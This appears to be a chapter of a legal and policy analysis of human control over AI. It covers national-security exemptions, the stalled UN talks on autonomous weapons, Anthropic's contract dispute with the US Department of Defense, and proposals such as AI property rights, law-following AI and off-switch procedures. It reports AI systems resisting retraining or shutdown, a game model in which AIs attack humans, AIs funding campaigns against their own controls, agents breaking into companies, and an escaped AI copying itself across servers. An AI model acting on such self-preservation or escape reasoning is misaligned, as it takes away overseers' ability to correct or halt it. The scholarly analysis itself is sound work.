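Governments use AI as well as regulate the companies that make it. An army that lets software choose targets can strike faster than one whose officers choose them, and a security service can watch more people with the same staff if software decides whom to watch. Step 4 of the argument for human control therefore applies to governments as users of AI. Unlike companies, governments can also exempt themselves from the laws they make.

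### What the security exemptions say

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. Neither an army nor a private contractor that runs a targeting program for it has to meet Article 14's requirement that people be able to oversee the system and halt it.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a firm sells face recognition software only to an intelligence service, the Act does not apply. If the firm also sells the software to the police, it must comply with the Act, although the intelligence service's own use remains exempt. The preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

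The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 of this Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence treats four kinds of activity differently:

- Public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf: each state must apply the treaty.
- Other companies: each state must address the risks, but it may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice and can change it later.
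- National security: a state need not apply the treaty, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions.
- National defence: the treaty does not apply at all.

A security service that used software to select people for surveillance would still have to respect the human rights law that already binds its country, but the treaty would add no enforceable duty. The treaty needed five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, and it binds only states that ratify it.

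These clauses show that governments wanted to keep their discretion over security, but not that they use it to weaken control. A defence ministry has a good reason not to publish how its systems work, since its enemies would read it. But the need for secrecy only explains why an inspector would need a security clearance, not why the inspector should have no standard to apply.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

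If international law should govern lethal AI, states have to agree on the rules. They have discussed them in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

The organisation Article 36 brought its phrase "meaningful human control" into these talks in 2014, in a briefing paper for a meeting of experts. The paper argued that states already expected people to control when, where and how weapons are used. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares four organisations' attempts to define the phrase and points out that three of them require that someone be able to intervene.

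The definition of human control would determine whether some existing weapons are allowed. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, wanted a commander to have enough time to deliberate about the target and a way to abort the attack quickly. The think tank CNAS required informed decisions, a tested weapon and trained operators, but did not require the power to intervene. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming mortar shells could meet the CNAS definition but would fail the committee's, because nobody has time to deliberate about a shell.

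The most recent attempt to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons failed on 21 November 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding rule. JURIST's report shows that the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes some states that were only open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. The CCW decides by consensus, so either country could block the others.

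In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), a critic of the outcome who writes a newsletter on the talks, describes how the text was cut back. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

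A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

The United States and Russia clearly want to keep their discretion for now, but their reasons are harder to establish. A government could keep people in charge of all its weapons and still refuse a treaty because it expected rivals to cheat. Russia's legal argument is partly right. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whether an officer or a program selects the target. But they do not specify how much an officer must know before relying on the program's selection, which a treaty could do.

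### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

When no treaty or statute sets a standard of human control, a supplier can try to set one in its contract. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare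 reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

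Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Formal notice of the designation arrived on 4 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned review under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company on 26 March, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But in April the Washington court declined to suspend the ban while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Department obtains AI during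 a war.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute before her. She thought a genuine fear of sabotage was inconsistent with Hegseth's proposal, shortly before the ban, to treat the company as essential to national security.

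The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other statute, which has a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform security tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic had argued it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that its good intentions made no difference under the statute.

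Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of terms the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems.

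### What the dispute says about step 4

In this case the company asked for a stricter limit than the government did. Anthropic already allowed some military uses of its AI, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it kept the two restrictions, and gave the court evidence that this could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Microsoft's draft code has not yet been tested in this way.

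The Department's conduct supports step 4 indirectly. It demanded the freedom to decide about autonomous weapons but did not announce that it would use them without human control, and Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". Still, a government that penalises one supplier for insisting on a limit gives other suppliers a reason not to ask for one.

The two restrictions would have been hard to enforce even if the Department had accepted them. Judge Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the Department uses Claude. If an officer broke the rule on surveillance, the company might never find out.

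Neither court had to decide how much human control the law requires. Judge Lin accepted that the Department may choose another supplier, so it could buy a model without the two restrictions even if Anthropic won every appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the Washington judges called AI "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. She seemed to think this gave the Department reason to distrust Claude. But the government has conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models, so her remark applies equally to any model that replaces it. The opacity she described is also a reason to keep people in control of any weapon that depends on such a model.

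### An officer who approves each target

Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare would not have covered a program that recommends targets and leaves the final decision to an officer. Rosa Villar, who studies AI targeting at the University of Aberdeen, considers such programs almost as dangerous to human judgment as weapons that fire on their own.

Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* starts from the rule in the laws of war that a civilian who takes part in the fighting loses his protection only while he is doing so. Whether an officer may attack him therefore depends on what he is doing at that moment, and she needs to know the circumstances to judge that. A targeting program gathers data such as phone signals and drone footage, finds features that match a pattern and presents the officer with a finished profile. She sees the program's conclusion but not the circumstances she would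 need to test it. Her approval therefore adds little to the decision, but it reassures the public that somebody has taken care to spare civilians, which creates a legitimacy that Villar calls illusory.

Koulu had the same suspicion about human overseers in EU policy, and disputed reports of twenty-second approvals in Gaza show how the problem might look in practice. Villar argues from how the programs are designed, and has no data on what officers see or how often they reject a recommendation. Her claim that AI cannot infer context is too broad now that models can read an intelligence report. But her argument doesn't need this claim, because an officer who receives only a profile lacks the context even if the program used it. Villar does not want a ban, and she accepts programs that display information and leave the officer to work out who is a lawful target.

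DiNapoli agrees that putting a human in the loop guarantees little, and he wants the Department to stop using the phrase. One of his objections is that anyone can change whether a human counts as in the loop by redefining the task. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving, but only supervises if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

He would instead require meaningful human control whenever the Department uses AI to develop, select or attack targets. He defines control as meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can do this when they design and test the system, operate it and supervise it. If they do less at one stage, they must do more at another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but stays close to a neighbour's child.

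DiNapoli also found a gap in the Department's rules. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing and controls that trained operators can understand, but it covers only weapon systems. In 2020 the Army tested three programs that worked in sequence. One compiled intelligence, the next generated target coordinates, and the last matched targets with weapons. None of them was a weapon, so the directive did not apply.

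His standard would close that gap, but it is weaker than the human-control condition. He rejects a general requirement that someone be able to intervene, because many countries already use defensive weapons that act too fast for anyone to do so. A system could therefore meet his standard because it tested well, even if nobody could stop it once it was running. The standard would also be departmental policy, so officials would apply it to themselves, and a later secretary could replace it by memo, as Hegseth did with the rules for AI contracts.

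### What leaders have promised

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The journalist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December that, in China's account, AI was to be kept "always under human control", while Trump said only that some "joint guardrails" were needed.

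Being "involved" is a low standard that even a hasty approval would meet. In the same month, the American delegation in Geneva resisted negotiating a binding rule on the subject.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could make the compact more than a declaration if they covered governments' own systems. But according to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so a statute that British courts could enforce will have to wait.

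Even a precise promise can be easy to withdraw. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli cites, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from decisions critical to the president's launching or ending a nuclear attack. The rule specified the use and the officials it covered, but it was executive policy, so no outsider could sue over a breach, and a later president could cancel it without Congress's approval.

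### Who can start a case, inspect and compel

According to step 5, human control must be a legal condition that binds governments too. That requires a body that can find and stop breaches. Suppose a security service uses a program to select 500 people a month for surveillance without their knowledge. One officer approves the list in a morning, which gives her about thirty seconds for each name.

| Body | Who can start a case | What it can inspect | What it can compel |
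|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary court | Someone who can show that the program harmed them | Evidence from the parties, unless secrecy rules protect it | Orders and damages, though judges often defer on security |
| Independent regulator | The regulator itself, often after a complaint | Secret files and systems, if the statute allows it | Anything from a recommendation to a veto, depending on the statute |
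| Constitutional court | People whose basic rights a law affects, sometimes before any harm | Mainly the law itself and the parties' evidence | The end of a law, even one that parliament supports |
| Weapons treaty | Usually only another state | Only what the treaty permits | Little beyond pressure from other states |
| European Court of Human Rights | An individual who has tried the national courts | Mainly the parties' evidence | A binding judgment, though the state chooses how to comply |

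An ordinary court would be little help to people who do not know that the service is watching them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and others who challenged a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. Even people who know what happened to them can fail. The owners of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan sued after American missiles destroyed it in 1998, but in 2010 the appeals court in Washington dismissed their claims, holding that judges may not review such a military decision. Anthropic got further than either group because the government had announced the penalty and the company could point to its losses.

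A regulator can act without waiting for a victim. In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept someone's communications normally takes effect only after a serving or retired senior judge has approved it. The judges' office also inspects the agencies' work. A judge asked to approve a list of 500 names would be as short of time as the officer, but she could ask how often the program had selected the wrong people and refuse to approve any list until the service had tested the program.

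A regulator's weakness is that the government may control its membership or budget. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programs, including secret ones. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of its members, leaving it with too few to make formal decisions.

Constitutional rules are harder to remove, and some courts apply them before anyone is hurt. Germany's Constitutional Court overturned the law on shooting down hijacked planes in a case brought by people who had never been on one. The court accepted that the law could affect them because they flew often. But constitutions use general terms such as "dignity", and a judge would have to decide from such a term whether thirty seconds is enough.

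Treaties matter most where countries fear one another, because each may loosen control of its AI to keep up with its rivals. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a member can demand an inspection of another member's sites at short notice. Inspections would be harder with autonomous weapons, because a drone that a pilot steers can look identical to one that selects its own targets, and a software update can turn one into the other.

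States that want a binding rule could also negotiate it outside the CCW, as Løvold suggests. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines that way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security. In 2021 its court ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. The private individuals and organisations that brought the case did not have to prove that the government had read their messages. However, Russia left the convention's system in 2022.

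No single body can do everything the 500 people need. A regulator with access to secret files is the most likely to discover that the officer has only thirty seconds per name. If the regulator can only make recommendations, someone must be able to take its findings to court. If parliament can abolish it after an embarrassing report, the constitution or a treaty must protect the regulator's independence.

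### The objection that only elected governments may decide

Hegseth objected to suppliers having a veto, and Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), contending that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

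This is a good objection against a company. Nobody elected Anthropic, and Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next supplier might use its contract to favour one side in a foreign war. So even someone who approves of Anthropic's two restrictions should prefer to see them in a statute.

The objection that only elected officials may decide is much weaker against a statute, because voters elect Congress too. The Department's own clause leaves room for a statute because it demands "all lawful uses". If Congress required that people be able to stop every weapon, using one that nobody could stop would no longer be lawful.

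Judges and regulators are usually unelected, but they can enforce a standard set by a legislature. Their role is harder to defend if they must also invent the standard, as they would under a law that required only "appropriate" control. A legislature that wants to answer the democratic objection should therefore specify what inspectors are to check, such as how quickly an officer must be able to halt an attack.

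A government might object that it cannot safely accept such rules when its enemies have none. DiNapoli answers that the same argument would count against every restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. The objection is still serious if an enemy gains a decisive advantage by removing human control from its weapons. Whether it would depends on facts about speed and reliability that armies keep secret.

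Suppose, finally, that Congress openly authorised weapons that nobody could stop. Under the full claim, even an elected legislature should not be free to do this. Its defenders can point out that the people most at risk would be foreigners, who cannot vote out the legislators responsible. This is a moral reason to limit what a majority may do, but those foreigners would still need a court willing to hear them. If they sued in Washington over an attack, the court would probably dismiss the case, as happened to the owners of the factory in Sudan.

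## Whether AI could be lawful without human control

A legislature that stopped requiring human control could still set another condition for running an AI system. Human control costs money and slows systems down, so the case for requiring it depends partly on whether an alternative would work as well. Legal scholars have proposed several, such as giving AI systems property they could lose or building them to refuse illegal orders. Most of these proposals concern systems that act more independently than today's, so the evidence for them is mostly theoretical models and comparisons with existing law.

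### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an owner's power to switch off an AI system could provoke a catastrophe, even though it looks like a safeguard. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, also helped to devise the A-corp. Their paper considers a future system that is roughly as capable as a human, can plan ahead, and has some goals its owner does not share.

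Present law treats an AI system with its own goals as property. If those goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain the system. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the owner, so the system has reason to disable them too.

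Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side for good, so a human attack includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

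If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and better for humans whatever the AIs do. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. The two developers who both skip a safety review face the same kind of problem.

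Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to delete them. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted. In their example, AIs that obey under this right would get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit them than leave them alone for 3,000. But this peace is fragile, because if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right because it costs them money.

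Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 it could gain by attacking, but they can repeat the exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. A court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but a contract not to go to war would be worthless because the loser would have no court left to sue in.

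### Whether the bargain would hold

Trade makes peace possible but not certain. A side that expects an attack should still attack, since it would otherwise get nothing. In the model, if trade is worth 5,001 in total, a player should trade only if at least 99.9% sure that the other side will too. If trade is worth 6,000, the required confidence falls to 50%, and at 10,000 to 17%. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains a stable outcome. They want to grant the rights early, before any AI is dangerous, partly to convince later systems that humans intend to trade.

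Both sides must also be patient. The total of 5,001 weights all exchanges equally, and Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later ones would generally only mean that more were needed. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. A 0.1% risk at each exchange that trade will break down has the same effect. Larger exchanges would solve the problem if each were worth more than 5 to each side.

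The model also assumes that an AI has lasting goals that money or computing power would help it achieve. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. These tests support the claim that an AI may resist retraining, but not that it would value savings. According to Anthropic, the Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 were recklessly pursuing tasks people had set them. An AI whose only goal is to finish a test has little use for property afterwards, so the threat of losing property would hardly restrain it.

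Finally, humans must have something to sell. An AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them, just as a lawyer may pay an accountant who is slower at tax returns than she is, because her own time is worth more in court. If the AI is short of computer chips, it can gain by paying people to maintain its servers, since people do not need those chips to live. But people do use energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of it would have reason to seize the power supply and let people starve.

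They also concede that trade would not restrain an AI powerful enough to win a war with almost no losses. They suggest keeping AIs from reaching that point by forbidding them to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would also deny AIs a general right to privacy and any right to copy themselves freely. Someone must enforce these rules against a system that may be cleverer than its inspectors. The proposal removes the owner's power to delete an AI at will, but it still relies on people to detect and prevent forbidden upgrades.

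### A human-controlled company above the AI

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a structure meant to give an AI system legal powers while keeping it under human control. The AI runs an operating company, which can own assets, make contracts and sell services. A holding company owns the operating company and acts as its director. The holding company bears ultimate liability and can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. A person controls the holding company. Argentina's president, by contrast, wanted to make human shareholders optional.

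The operating company's articles would prohibit weapons work and require quarterly public reports and a yearly outside audit. If the AI broke criminal law, for example, it would immediately lose its autonomy and the holding company would take over. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus, where one company can serve as another's director.

An old fear is that businesses would hide behind electronic persons. Brensing answers that the holding company remains liable, and that courts can look behind it if someone has used it to evade the law. But courts seldom do so, and if the holding company has only $10,000, a victim can't recover much from it either.

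The human at the top formally has all the control the condition requires, but it is less certain that she could use it. If the AI signs 2,000 contracts a day and she relies on the quarterly reports, it may have signed 180,000 contracts of a harmful type before she learns of them. She would not know to intervene sooner unless someone monitored the company's logs every day. Brensing writes that the holding structure would satisfy the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight. However, Article 14 requires that people be able to understand and interrupt the system, and the holding structure alone cannot show that they can.

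Two other features could weaken her control over time. Brensing wants arbitrary shutdowns to carry reputational and legal risks. This would protect the AI from a capricious owner, but it might also make a sensible one hesitate in an emergency. The company would also spend half its net profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities. An AI's earnings could therefore help fund a campaign against the law that keeps a human in control of it. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy political influence because it could help them escape control.

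### AI that refuses illegal orders

An employee who dumps chemicals in a river because his boss told him to has broken the law himself. This gives him a reason to refuse, which makes it harder for the boss to get the chemicals dumped. A boss who can use software that carries out any order doesn't face this obstacle.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey the law. By agents they mean systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal, such an agent should reject illegal actions even when they would serve the people it works for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Agency law assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law, so that an employer cannot profit by having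 someone else do the harm.

On Kurki's view of personhood as a bundle, a legislature could impose this duty on an AI without giving it any rights. It would still have to decide which laws an AI is capable of breaking. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to software. Some acts are also harmless when a person does them but damaging when an AI does them at superhuman speed or on a vast scale. For example, many trading agents could learn to get round safeguards that regulators designed to stop humans from manipulating financial markets. The market might then stop working even though each agent obeyed the letter of the law.

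### When the danger is the person in control

A tyrant can satisfy the human-control condition. A president who orders software to identify opposition supporters and stop their pensions is an identifiable person in full control of it, if he knows what it is doing and can direct, correct and halt it. The condition only restricts what machines may do without people, so it does not limit what people may use them to do.

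Until now, rulers have needed many helpers. Suppose the president's order would once have needed 500 officials to carry it out, each with a 1% chance of refusing publicly or telling a journalist. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would refuse or talk was over 99%. If one loyal official can do the job with obedient software, the chance falls to 1%.

Software that refused illegal orders could restore some of this protection. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider it essential to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. This verification would mean little if the president's own staff did it, so a body he cannot dismiss needs to do it.

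Law-following AI would protect people only as well as the law does. In 1950, such a system at a Dutch bank would have turned away a married woman who lacked her husband's permission. A president who controls parliament can change the law to make an order legal before giving it. A model that followed only the law would have carried out any lawful surveillance for the US Department of Defense, including the kind Anthropic wanted to exclude.

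The president might also have engineers retrain the software until it stopped refusing. Human control as usually defined makes this easier, because it includes the power to correct a system. One solution is to let the president halt the software at any time but require the consent of a judge or an independent inspector to change what it refuses. A system that refuses an order can still obey a command to stop, so this limits the president's power to direct the software while keeping it under control.

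Dividing control is harder when the software is wrong about the law. If it mistakenly refuses to pay a month's pensions, someone must overrule it within days. Giving the president that power would defeat the purpose of dividing control, but a court could hold it without weakening the safeguard, as long as the court could act quickly and the government obeyed its rulings.

### Rights for AI, with an off-switch

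Some critics of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, worry that rights would make a dangerous system harder to shut down. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the law could grant AI systems rights and still require each one to have an off-switch. They ask what American law should do if a future AI qualified as a natural person, the category that human beings belong to. They do not think any current system qualifies or recommend building one that would.

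They set aside companies run by AI, because the state can already dissolve a company. This is too quick, since dissolving a company does not stop its software. Their main argument concerns an AI that is a person in its own right, and it goes like this:

1. Such an AI would plausibly have a right to continue existing, comparable to a human's right to life.
2. Deleting it would violate that right.
3. Suspending it would not, if someone saved its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state, so that it could resume where it stopped.
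4. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, as quarantine restricts a human's.
5. The law already allows the state to restrict liberty for public safety, provided it follows a fair procedure.

The third step has no close human parallel, because a person in quarantine loses weeks of her life, while a suspended AI would experience nothing and would not age. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which suggests that storage is affordable.

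Alexander and Simon sketch a procedure in which a trusted AI without personhood would watch for signs of danger and suspend a suspect system at once. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because the suspended system could not speak, a representative it had chosen in advance would argue for it. The board could restore the system or keep it suspended, subject to appeal and regular review, and the government might have to justify each extension. Treatment could include retraining. Deletion would be possible only after a trial for a grave crime, under the same standards as a death penalty.

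False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a country has a million AI persons, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor detects 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the rest. It would suspend 99 dangerous systems and 9,999 harmless ones. American courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the individual's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. The risk of error here would be very high, but the harm to each system would be small if the board could hear its case quickly, which it might not be able to do with 10,098 cases. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that predicting which systems are dangerous may be the most controversial part of their plan.

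They also hope that the procedure would make AIs more willing to accept an off-switch, since an AI that expects a pause and a hearing has less reason to resist than one that expects deletion. However, their suggested criteria for personhood include a strong inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises. The systems most likely to resist shutdown would probably not meet these criteria, so they would receive no rights and would lack this reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, propose rights for misaligned systems because those are the systems they fear.

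The procedure gives people less control than the phrase "mandatory off-switch" suggests. Software makes the first decision to suspend, and AI persons help decide whether a dangerous system returns. A country could increase human control by giving a human official her own switch and leaving the final vote to the human members. Excluding AI members from that vote would be hard to justify to AI persons who were equal under the law.

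### Checking the law before each act

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) keeps AI systems as legal objects. Under its proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an independent registry would link each AI agent to at least one identified legal person. Digital legal instruments, cryptographically attached to the agent, would set out what it may do. As the agent worked, software would check its acts against these instruments, taking account of the statutes, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment.

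Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent spend up to $10,000 on parts. If the government bans trade with one supplier at noon, an automated legal check could block a payment to that supplier at 12:01. No employee has to notice the new rule or approve the purchase. People use their judgment when they set the limits, and they can later revoke the agent's authority, a power Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch".

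A spending limit is easy to check, but a judge may need weeks to decide whether a contract was unfair. Who writes the instrument also matters. Blycha and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme as a case of automated decisions that caused widespread harm without adequate legal control. Its software calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, which the government later conceded was unlawful. An automatic check would have prevented this only if it had contained the correct rule, and the department that wanted the money might have written in the wrong one.

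Registration would make it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent, which took five days after the break-in at Hugging Face. Identifying the owner made legal action possible, and on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. But registration would probably not have prevented the break-in, because an agent can break in before its victim checks whether it is registered. Blycha and colleagues themselves list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

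The registry would also not guarantee human control, because a legal person can be a company. Unless the law required a human to be ultimately responsible, a company run by AI could register as the party responsible for other AI agents.

### How defenders of human control can reply

All five proposals still rely on people to some extent. Defenders of the human-control condition can therefore accept much of what the proposals contain as additions to human control, while denying that any of them could replace it.

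| Proposal | Step of the argument it challenges | What people can still do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to trade and own property (Salib and Goldstein) | Step 3, because an owner's power to delete an AI may cause the conflict it is meant to prevent | Regulate and inspect AIs, but not delete them at will | Courts and regulators |
| A holding company above the AI (Brensing) | Step 5, because the company's own articles set much of the level of control | Veto decisions and shut the AI down | The holding company, auditors and courts |
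| Law-following AI (O'Keefe and colleagues) | Step 3, because people in control may use AI unlawfully | Give lawful orders, and stop the system if its design allows | Developers, and whoever verifies the system |
| Rights with an off-switch (Alexander and Simon) | Step 2, because AI persons share in decisions about human safety | Suspend an AI and take part in reviewing its case | A monitoring AI, a review board and courts |
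| Autonomy Under Law (Blycha and colleagues) | Step 3 in part, because automatic checks replace much human supervision | Set limits in advance and revoke authority | A registry, software and courts |

Defenders can also object that two of the proposals assume the condition has already failed. Salib and Goldstein want to make peace with AIs that people cannot reliably control, but the condition would forbid anyone to run such systems. They say that banning these systems until researchers can make them safe might be wise, if it were feasible. Alexander and Simon also accept that a ban may be "Plan A" and offer their own scheme as "Plan B". These scholars disagree with defenders of human control more about whether a ban could work while companies and governments are racing each other than about what would be best.

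A country could require human control now and keep in reserve a plan for bargaining with an uncontrollable AI. But Salib and Goldstein want to grant AIs rights before such systems exist, and they admit that the rights could be hard to withdraw once AIs are part of everyday life. By then, many people would have contracts with AIs and would lose money if the law required the AIs to be switched off. Defenders of human control therefore have reason to oppose granting the rights early, even if they would bargain in an emergency.

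The proposals also do little to meet the demand in step 2 that only people exercise power over people. An AI that pays its debts and obeys the law is preferable to one that does neither, but it has no more authority to decide a pension claim. Someone who accepts step 2 could support letting AIs trade freely and still want to keep them out of courts and ministries.

Law-following AI is harder for defenders to answer, because requiring human control does not protect the pensioners if the president is the one in control. To protect them, defenders would have to add that no single person may hold all the powers that control involves, and that no one has the power to give certain orders.

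The human-control condition is also of limited use against an AI that has already escaped. Such a system might pay its bills, break no other law and have copied itself to servers in forty countries. It would be operating unlawfully under the condition, but nobody could comply with a judge's order to switch it off. The judge could punish the people who released it, but to influence the system itself, she would need something it wanted, which Salib and Goldstein propose to give it.
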